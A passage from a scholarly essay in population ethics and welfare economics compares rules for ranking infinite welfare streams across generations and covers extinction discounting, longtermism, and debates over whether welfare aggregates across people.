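The alternating streams (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) illustrate the proof. Swapping generations 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on turns each stream into the other, so neither can be better. Suppose they tie. By strong Pareto, (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...) is worse than (1, 0, 1, 0, ...), and therefore worse than (0, 1, 0, 1, ...). But swapping generations 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on exchanges (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...) and (0, 1, 0, 1, ...), so (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...) would also have to be better, which is a contradiction. The alternating streams therefore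 cannot tie either, so they are incomparable.

Goodman and Lederman then ask which comparisons remain possible. Lauwers and Vallentyne had defended a rule that compares total gains with total losses and leaves two streams unranked when both totals are infinite. If welfare has only two levels, this rule makes every comparison that any ranking with the two axioms can make. The same holds if each stream contains only finitely many different levels and the ranking also satisfies a third axiom, quasi-independence, which requires that mixing two streams with the same third stream in the same proportions preserve their ranking.

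For streams with finitely many levels, the gains-and-losses rule coincides with the Basu–Mitra rule, and both rank two streams exactly when only finitely many generations gain or only finitely many lose. Basu and Mitra had shown that every ranking that satisfies strong Pareto, finite anonymity and a form of additivity agrees with their rule wherever it ranks two streams. Goodman and Lederman showed that if such a ranking is also independent of order, it cannot rank any other pairs of these streams.

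That maximum excludes some comparisons that seem easy. When we move from (0, ½, 0, ½, ...) to (1, 0, 1, 0, ...), half of all generations gain 1 and the other half lose ½. The catching-up criterion favours the move, but the gains-and-losses rule does not rank the streams. Counting the generations in another order could place a million losers between one winner and the next, so the rule cannot take into account that winners and losers occur equally often in the original order. If the positions are dates, this discards useful information.

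An egalitarian has a reason to reject quasi-independence. Finite anonymity makes (1, 0, 0, ...) and (0, 1, 0, ...) tie. Quasi-independence then requires a tie between their averages with (0, 1, 0, ...), which are (½, ½, 0, ...) and (0, 1, 0, ...), although the first is more equal. Without quasi-independence, a ranking that satisfies the other two axioms can place (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) above (0, ½, 0, ½, ...), because every gain is 1 and every loss is only ½.

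The maximality result also fails if a stream can contain infinitely many welfare levels. In a move from (0, 1, 0, ½, 0, ⅓, ...) to (1, 0, 1, 0, ...), half the generations gain 1 each and the others lose 1, ½, ⅓ and so on. The gains and the losses both have infinite totals, so the gains-and-losses rule does not rank the two streams. Goodman and Lederman construct a larger ranking that still satisfies all three axioms and places the second stream higher, because infinitely many generations gain a fixed amount while the losses shrink to zero. They leave open whether a largest ranking exists in this setting. They also correct Lauwers and Vallentyne's derivation of the gains-and-losses rule, which relied on a principle about infinitely many transfers that the rule violates.

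### Rules that protect the worst-off

The leximin rule protects the worst-off by not adding up gains across generations. At each horizon, it compares the worst-off generation in each of the two streams up to that point. If these are equally well off, it compares the second worst-off, and so on. In the overtaking version, one stream is better than another if it wins this comparison at every horizon after some point.

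Lauwers contrasts leximin with adding up welfare in an example with three streams, all of which end in 0.5 for ever:

| Stream | Early generations | Total shortfall from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| x | 3,001 at 0.3 | 600.2 |
| y | 2,000 at 0.2 | 600 |
| z | 1,000 at 0.1 and 1,000 at 0.3 | 600 |

The Basu–Mitra rule ranks y and z equally and both above x. Leximin ranks x first and z last, because the worst-off generation has 0.3 in x and 0.1 in z.

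Leximin overtaking satisfies strong Pareto and finite anonymity, so it avoids the objection about neglect. It also avoids the objection about sacrifice when the policy would make early generations the worst-off. But it lets a tiny loss to one generation outweigh large gains to every later one. Like the infimum rule, it ranks a constant 0.5 above (0.499, 1, 1, 1, ...).

Rank-discounted utilitarianism is more moderate and covers every bounded stream. Let ℓ be the long-run floor, and list the welfare levels below it from the lowest upwards as $u_{[1]}, u_{[2]}$ and so on. With untransformed welfare levels and a factor β between 0 and 1, the value of the stream is

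$$R(u)=\ell+(1-\beta)\sum_{r}\beta^{\,r-1}\bigl(u_{[r]}-\ell\bigr).$$

Each generation below the floor lowers the value by an amount that depends on its rank. Generations above the floor don't appear in the formula.

Sustainable discounted utilitarianism compares each generation with its own future instead of ranking all generations at once. Its value S satisfies

$$S(u_1,u_2,\ldots)=\begin{cases}(1-\delta)\,u_1+\delta\,S(u_2,u_3,\ldots) & \text{if } u_1\le S(u_2,u_3,\ldots),\\[2pt] S(u_2,u_3,\ldots) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

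*Sustainable recursive social welfare functions* (Asheim, Mitra and Tungodden, 2006) calculates S by starting at a late date, valuing everything after it at the long-run floor, and working backwards. The value of S is the limit of the results as the starting date gets later.

For the stream (0.8, 0.2, 0.6, 0.6, ...) with δ = 0.9, the value from generation 3 on is 0.6. Generation 2's welfare is lower than that and brings the value down to 0.56. Generation 1's welfare is above 0.56, so it doesn't count. At 0.58, it would be below the long-run floor of 0.6 but still wouldn't count, whereas under rank-discounting it would.

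This rule satisfies stationarity, which rank-discounting violates, but it violates finite anonymity and another of Koopmans's conditions, which says that the ranking of two streams that differ only in their first two periods must not depend on later periods. Suppose the first two generations have either (0, 0.75) or (0.25, 0.25). If everyone later has 1, the rule ranks the first option higher, by about 0.878 to 0.858. If everyone later has 0.25, it ranks the second higher, by 0.25 to 0.225. The generation at 0.75 is the second worst-off in the first case and the best-off in the second, which is a plausible reason to treat the two cases differently.

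Asheim, Kamaga and Zuber proposed strongly anonymous utilitarianism in their 2022 paper and developed it in *Exploring infinite population utilitarianism under strong anonymity* (2024). It is for futures that contain different people, with no natural way to match them. For each stream, it lists the welfare levels below the long-run floor from the lowest upwards. If only finitely many levels are below the floor, it fills the remaining places with the floor. It then compares two streams by the total gains and losses between their lists, measured either in plain welfare or in a transformed version that gives priority to the worse off.

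This rule always ranks a stream with a higher long-run floor above one with a lower floor, so raising the floor from 0.5 to 0.501 outweighs the ruin of any finite number of early generations. As β approaches one, the limiting rule of rank-discounted utilitarianism agrees with strongly anonymous utilitarianism on every pair of streams that the latter ranks, so the protection against sacrifice depends on keeping β below one.

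We can test all these rules on three changes. The cure raises the first thousand generations from 0 to 1 while everyone later stays at 1. The bonus raises the same generations from 0.5 to 1 while everyone later stays at 0.5. The policy lowers them from 1 to 0 and raises everyone later from 0.5 to 0.501. We set the discount factors to 0.99.

| Rule | Cure | Bonus | Policy | Complaint answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
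| Basu–Mitra, overtaking, catching-up, limit of discounting | better | better | better | Neglect |
| Gains and losses | better | better | better | Neglect |
| Leximin overtaking | better | better | worse | Both |
| Rank-discounted | better | tie | worse | Sacrifice, within limits; neglect of the badly off |
| Sustainable discounted | better | tie | worse | Sacrifice, within limits; neglect of the badly off |
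| Strongly anonymous | better | tie | better | Neglect of the badly off |

The two discounted rules limit sacrifice without forbidding it. They would accept the policy if the discount factor were above about 0.999998.

### When a generation above the long-run floor counts for nothing

The bonus makes no difference to the last three rules in the table because it goes to generations that are already at the long-run floor. It makes no difference to the threshold-count rule from 2026 either. Under sustainable discounted utilitarianism, a generation above the floor never counts, because the value of the future after any date is at most the floor.

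For the two discounted rules, the blind spot follows from continuity and Hammond equity for the future. Under the equity axiom, as under weak non-substitution, an equal gain to all later generations justifies a loss to the first, but only if the later generations are equally well off and the first remains better off than they are.

The axiom appeals to both utilitarians and egalitarians. Suppose that the first generation falls from 0.9 to 0.7 and every later generation rises from 0.5 to 0.501. We can reach the same result by transferring 0.001 from the first generation to each of the next 200, and then raising all the generations after those by 0.001. Each transfer goes from a better-off generation to a worse-off one without changing their order, and the last step harms nobody.

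Asheim and colleagues prove that if a continuous ordering satisfies Hammond equity for the future, raising the first generation above a constant tail never makes a stream better. Suppose that (0.8, ½, ½, ...) were better than a constant ½. By continuity, (0.8, ½, ½, ...) would also be better than (½ + b, ½, ½, ...) for some small b > 0. Hammond equity for the future implies that (½ + b, ½ + c, ½ + c, ...) is at least as good as (0.8, ½, ½, ...) for every positive c smaller than b. As c shrinks to zero, continuity implies that (½ + b, ½, ½, ...) is also at least as good as (0.8, ½, ½, ...), which is a contradiction.

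The axiom alone does not protect anyone from sacrifice. The catching-up criterion and leximin overtaking both satisfy it, but the catching-up criterion accepts the policy and leximin overtaking rejects the policy. Both count gains above the floor because neither satisfies continuity.

Strongly anonymous utilitarianism also lacks sup-norm continuity and satisfies only a weaker kind, based on the sum of the differences between two streams. Its insensitivity comes mainly from strong anonymity and extends beyond early generations. The alternating stream has a long-run floor of 0, so the rule ignores all its 1s and ranks it equal to permanent misery.

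Asheim, Kamaga and Zuber reply that the blind spot rarely matters in a productive economy, where treating generations equally makes welfare rise towards a ceiling. They prove that in Ramsey's growth model, if capital starts at or below the level that supports the highest sustainable consumption, their rule selects a path that never declines and wastes nothing.

The rule permits waste if the economy starts with more capital than it needs for the highest sustainable consumption. Suppose that a stock of k produces 2√k units of output, and whatever people do not consume becomes the next generation's capital. The highest sustainable consumption is then 1, which requires a stock of 1. A first generation with a stock of 2.25 produces 3 units, so it can consume 2 and leave 1, and every later generation can consume 1. It could also consume 1, throw 1 away and leave 1. The rule ranks the two paths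 equally, as do the two discounted rules, while the catching-up criterion ranks the first one higher.

The same problem arises if climate change or the loss of a resource will permanently lower welfare from 1 to ½. A disease that lowers the first thousand generations' welfare to ½ before that happens would make the future no worse under any of the three rules.

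## Very long finite futures and the chance of extinction

Early generations keep some weight if the future is finite. In the average welfare of N generations, each has a weight of 1/N, which is tiny for large N but never zero.

Khan and Stinchcombe quote an estimate by Asheim that suggests a realistic value of N. If the Earth stays habitable for another 500 million years and the population stays at 10 billion, future people will outnumber those alive today by roughly 10 million to one. With 25-year generations, 500 million years is 20 million generations.

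The table shows how two options change average welfare in futures of different lengths. One is the cure for the first thousand generations, and the other is the policy that ruins those generations to give everyone later an extra 0.001.

| Number of generations | Effect of the cure | Effect of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | +0.01 | −0.009 |
| 1 million | +0.001 | −0.000001 |
| 20 million | +0.00005 | +0.00095 |
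| Infinite (long-run average) | 0 | +0.001 |

The cure is an improvement in every finite future, so the tie in the last row arises only because the model is infinite. The verdict on the policy does not depend on the infinite model, because the policy's gains outweigh its losses in any finite future of more than 1,001,000 generations.

In a finite future, those gains can be too small to make up for the early loss. With 20 million generations, a gain of 0.00001 to everyone after the first thousand would add only about 200 units, against a loss of 1,000. A tail-only ordering that satisfies uniform Pareto would rank that trade as an improvement, even if the gain were a million times smaller.

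The conflict between the axioms disappears too. Average welfare over N generations satisfies strong Pareto, anonymity and continuity together. Diamond's proof needs finer and finer grids of welfare levels, and N generations can hold only a limited number of levels. But a full unit of welfare for one generation raises the average by only 1/N, or 0.00000005 when N is 20 million. A planner who estimated the average welfare of each future separately would never detect this difference, and would do better to add up the gains and losses between the two futures.

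Endless delay also stops being a puzzle in a finite future, because there is a best date to start. If generation n starts the project that lowers its own welfare from 1 to 0 and gives every later generation 2, total welfare over N generations is 2N − n − 1, so each generation of delay lowers the total by one. In the version where waiting slightly improves the project, no date was best in an infinite future. With a million generations, the best date is about generation 100, and with 100 million it is about generation 1,000.

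### Extinction discounting

A planner does not know N. Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2020), in *Fundamental Utilitarianism and Intergenerational Equity with Extinction Discounting*, deal with this by weighting each generation's welfare by the probability that the generation will exist. If $\sigma_t$ is the probability that humanity survives past date t, and $G_t$ is the set of people born at that date, the value of a future is

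$$W=\sum_{t}\sigma_t\sum_{i\in G_t}u_i .$$

If the risk of extinction is 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of surviving a century is about 90 per cent, the chance of surviving a millennium is about 37 per cent, and the expected length of the future is about 1,000 years. With a stable population and bounded welfare, expected total welfare is finite, and the welfare of people alive now counts fully toward it.

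The argument for these weights starts from a thought experiment by the economists William Vickrey and John Harsanyi, in which an impartial planner chooses as if facing an equal chance of becoming each person. No such lottery exists for infinitely many people, so Chichilnisky and her co-authors make the chance of becoming a given person proportional to the probability that the person's generation exists. Conditional on existing, everyone has the same chance. This lottery is possible only if the expected number of people is finite, which rules out fast population growth. With an extinction risk of 0.1 per cent a year, population growth of 0.2 per cent a year for ever would make the expected number infinite.

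Extinction discounting has a different rationale from the pure time preference that Ramsey condemned, though both give later lives less weight. With a pure time preference of 2 per cent a year, a life that starts in 35 years counts for half as much as an identical life that starts now, even if both are certain to happen. With an extinction risk of 0.1 per cent a year, the later life counts for about 97 per cent as much, because it has a 3 per cent chance of never happening.

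Like ordinary discounting, this approach limits how much early generations can be asked to sacrifice for later ones. With 25-year generations, the expected number of later generations is about 39, so reducing the first generation's well-being from 1 to 0 is justified only if every later generation gains more than about 0.025. Even raising all later generations from 0 to 1 could not justify reducing the first thousand to 0, because humanity would almost certainly die out before the thousandth generation had lived.

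The drawback is that the very distant future gets almost no weight. The chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 0.005 per cent, and all the welfare after that date counts for about as much as 16 days of welfare now. A defender can say that people who would live then get little weight because they will probably never exist, not because they matter less. This reply depends on an accurate estimate of the extinction risk.

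Formally, the criterion is still a dictatorship of the present. Chichilnisky and colleagues respond by allowing a probability ω that humanity never dies out. They give a weight of 1 − ω to the discounted sum and a weight of ω to a term that depends only on the tail. This connects Chichilnisky's mixed criterion with a real uncertainty. Oddly, though, any suffering by the first thousand generations would count in the scenarios where humanity eventually dies out but not in the one where it survives for ever, even though the suffering would be exactly the same in both.

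The model is also limited because it treats the risk of extinction as fixed. Chichilnisky and colleagues have in mind hazards such as supervolcanoes, gamma-ray bursts and the gradual brightening of the sun, which they assume human action barely affects. But some risks depend on what people do, and a model with fixed risks cannot evaluate a policy that reduces them. For example, permanently halving a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent would double the expected length of the future from 1,000 to 2,000 years.

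### Infinite populations as limits of finite ones

Khan and Stinchcombe keep the infinite future. They take a limit of finite populations in which every generation has equal weight, and use hyperreal numbers to make that limit behave like a very large finite population. It runs from generation 0 to generation T, where T is an infinitely large whole number. Each generation has weight 1/(T + 1), which is greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive fraction.

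The construction gives equal treatment a stronger and more natural meaning. In the limit population, the first half of history can be swapped with the second, and Khan and Stinchcombe require this swap to make no difference. An ordinary stream has no second half, so the swap is impossible there. However, no rearrangement can turn a future in which 99 per cent of generations do well into one in which 1 per cent do, because rearranging a finite population never changes such shares. The model therefore avoids the most implausible ties that strong anonymity creates in ordinary streams. Together with axioms such as continuity, monotonicity and aversion to inequality, this form of equal treatment requires a planner to rank futures by the average of φ(u), where φ is an increasing function that may give priority to the worse off.

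Khan and Stinchcombe's method neglects early generations because its last step rounds the average to the nearest ordinary number. The cure raises the average by 1,000/(T + 1), which rounds to zero. They acknowledge that the rounding makes it equally acceptable for early generations to live so wastefully that their successors need immense sacrifices to recover, or to make immense sacrifices themselves.

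They suggest keeping the infinitesimal differences instead, and report from preliminary results that this may solve the problem. The cure would then count, but the policy would still rank as an improvement, as it does with the tie-breaker based on early welfare. Keeping the infinitesimal differences would also lose the limit that a finite N places on how small the later gains can be.

The infinite model also exaggerates some differences between averaging and discounting. In Khan and Stinchcombe's fishery model, a planner with any fixed discount factor below one accepts a risk that eventually wipes out the fish, while a planner who maximises the long-run average does not. But as the discount factor approaches one, the chance that the fish survive any given number of generations approaches 100 per cent, so a patient enough discounter would probably preserve them over a finite future too.

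### Longtermism and the first thousand years

The closest view in practical ethics to a tail-only ordering comes from longtermism, which Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad describe in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025) as roughly the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. In an early and much-quoted statement, the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill wrote in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2019) that when evaluating actions, we can "in the first instance often simply ignore all the effects" in the first 100 or even 1,000 years. Short-run effects act as "little more than tie-breakers".

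The calculation behind this passage gives near-term effects their full weight. If two actions differ in value by an average of ΔS per year during the first t years and by ΔL per year from then until the end of the future at T, the total difference is

$$t\cdot\Delta S+(T-t)\cdot\Delta L .$$

Greaves and MacAskill assume a 1 per cent chance that civilisation lasts for a billion years, which contributes 10 million years to its expected length. This is 100,000 centuries, so a very small long-run effect can outweigh a large effect during the next hundred years.

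In a very long finite future, long-run effects don't always outweigh near-term ones. Suppose one action adds 1 unit a year for a century, or 100 units. Another adds nothing at first and then an expected 0.00002 units a year for 10 million years, or 200 units, so it is better. If it added only 0.000005 units a year, its total would be 50 and the first action would be better. A rule that used near-term effects only to break ties would rank the second action higher in both cases.

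The passage is nevertheless easy to read as making the stronger claim. Masrani (2020), in *against longtermism*, took it to mean that one should simply ignore consequences within the first 100 to 1,000 years. That reading leaves out "in the first instance" and "often", and treats a shortcut for finding the best actions as a claim about what matters. But the passage's phrase "simply ignore" gives readers little indication that near-term welfare has the same weight as any other.

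Greaves and MacAskill state the thesis differently in the 2021 version of *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. They now claim that in the most important decisions, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good then than in the near future. They add that they make "only comparative claims" and do not think the available near-future benefits are small in absolute terms.

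The argument compares the largest near-future benefit with the largest far-future benefit that we can get without net harm in the near future. Suppose these are 1 and 100. The best option overall then has a value of at least 100, so any option within 10 per cent of the best has a value of at least 90. At most 1 of this can come from the near future, so at least 89 comes from the far future.

Near-term effects can still change the ranking, even when the options are not tied on the far future. An option with 99.5 units in the far future and 1 in the near future beats an option with 100 in the far future and 0 in the near future, because its total is 100.5 rather than 100.

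The condition about net harm also separates this argument from a case for sacrificing the present, but it does not forbid such sacrifices. Under the total utilitarianism that Greaves and MacAskill use for their main calculations, a near-term harm would still be justified if the long-run benefit were large enough. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney later distinguish a minimal form of longtermism, which the standard arguments support, from a more expansive form. They do not settle which is more plausible.

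### How the risk of extinction changes the comparison

Whether we can set the first thousand years aside depends heavily on the risk of extinction. If we knew that the risk was 0.1 per cent a year, the years after the first thousand would make up only 37 per cent of the expected future, so there would be no general reason to ignore the first thousand.

The longtermist argument relies on the possibility that the risk is much lower. Greaves and MacAskill cite an estimate that humanity would last at least another 87,000 years on average if it faced only natural causes of extinction, which corresponds to a risk of about 0.001 per cent a year. Even a small chance that the risk is very low can account for most of the expected length of the future. Suppose there is a 99 per cent chance that the yearly risk is 0.1 per cent and a 1 per cent chance that it is one in a million. The expected length of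 the future is then about 11,000 years instead of 1,000, and 94 per cent of it lies beyond the first thousand years.

Greaves and MacAskill consider futures that range from 10¹⁴ lives, if humanity stays on Earth and survives about as long as a typical mammal species, to 10⁴⁵, if digital minds spread across the Milky Way. Increasing the probability of the largest future by 10⁻³⁵ would be worth as much in expectation as 10 billion lives today. The present generation still has positive weight, but too little to matter when its interests conflict with such a future. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that their argument may depend on how we should treat very small probabilities.

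Letting the long run outweigh early generations therefore has nearly the same consequences as ignoring them when the two conflict most extremely. The views still differ when there is no conflict, as with the cure, or when two actions have similar long-run effects.

### Whether welfare adds up across people

The complaint about sacrifice still applies to the finite model because the model adds up small gains to many people, a step that some philosophers reject. Moreno (2022), in *Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?*, draws on a 1977 article by John Taurek. In one of Taurek's cases, six people will die without a drug, and one of them, David, needs the whole supply, while the other five need a fifth each. Saving the five is better for each of them and worse for David, but Taurek denies that it is better overall, because there is nobody for whom five survivals are better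 than one. Moreno adopts the philosopher Weyma Lübbe's version, in which we should toss a coin to give each of the six a 50 per cent chance.

Moreno's view still lets us compare how much each person has at stake. It therefore supports the cure, which helps some people and conflicts with nobody's claim. It also counts against the policy, because each early generation loses a thousand times as much as any later generation gains, and the number of later generations doesn't matter on this view.

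Greaves and MacAskill reply that any plausible moral theory must explain why ordinary constraints give way when millions of lives are at stake. They think that any such explanation will lead back to longtermism. Moreno offers three answers:

- Saving additional people is better whenever it does not come at someone else's expense.
- People who do not yet know where a disaster will strike can all agree to a policy of saving the larger group, because it gives each of them a better chance.
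- Catastrophes are terrible for the individuals in them, which makes each person's claim to help very strong.

The second answer does not apply to future generations. People alive today already know that they are in the early group, so favouring the more numerous later generations would not improve their chances. None of the answers explains why ten thousand fatal car accidents are worse than one other fatal accident. Moreno grants that such cases are a great challenge.

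A view that rejects aggregation could still favour the far future, because so many people may live then that those with the most to gain from our help are probably among them. But the chance that anything we do will help a particular person in the far future is very small. Moreno concludes that the view probably supports a focus on the near and medium term.

Heikkinen (2022) argues that the challenge to longtermism remains even if more deaths make an outcome worse, because we might not be obliged to prevent the worse outcome. Partial aggregation, a less radical position, takes the number of people into account only when the individual claims are similar in strength. It would favour saving a million generations over saving one from the same harm, but still reject the policy however long the future is.

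Partial aggregation protects early generations and avoids Taurek's most implausible verdicts, but it cannot give a transitive ordering. Suppose that losses of 0.5 to enough generations are worse than a loss of 1 to one generation, that losses of 0.25 to even more generations are worse still, and so on. After ten steps, each loss is about 0.001. By transitivity, enough of these losses would be worse than the original loss of 1, but under partial aggregation no number of losses that small can outweigh it.
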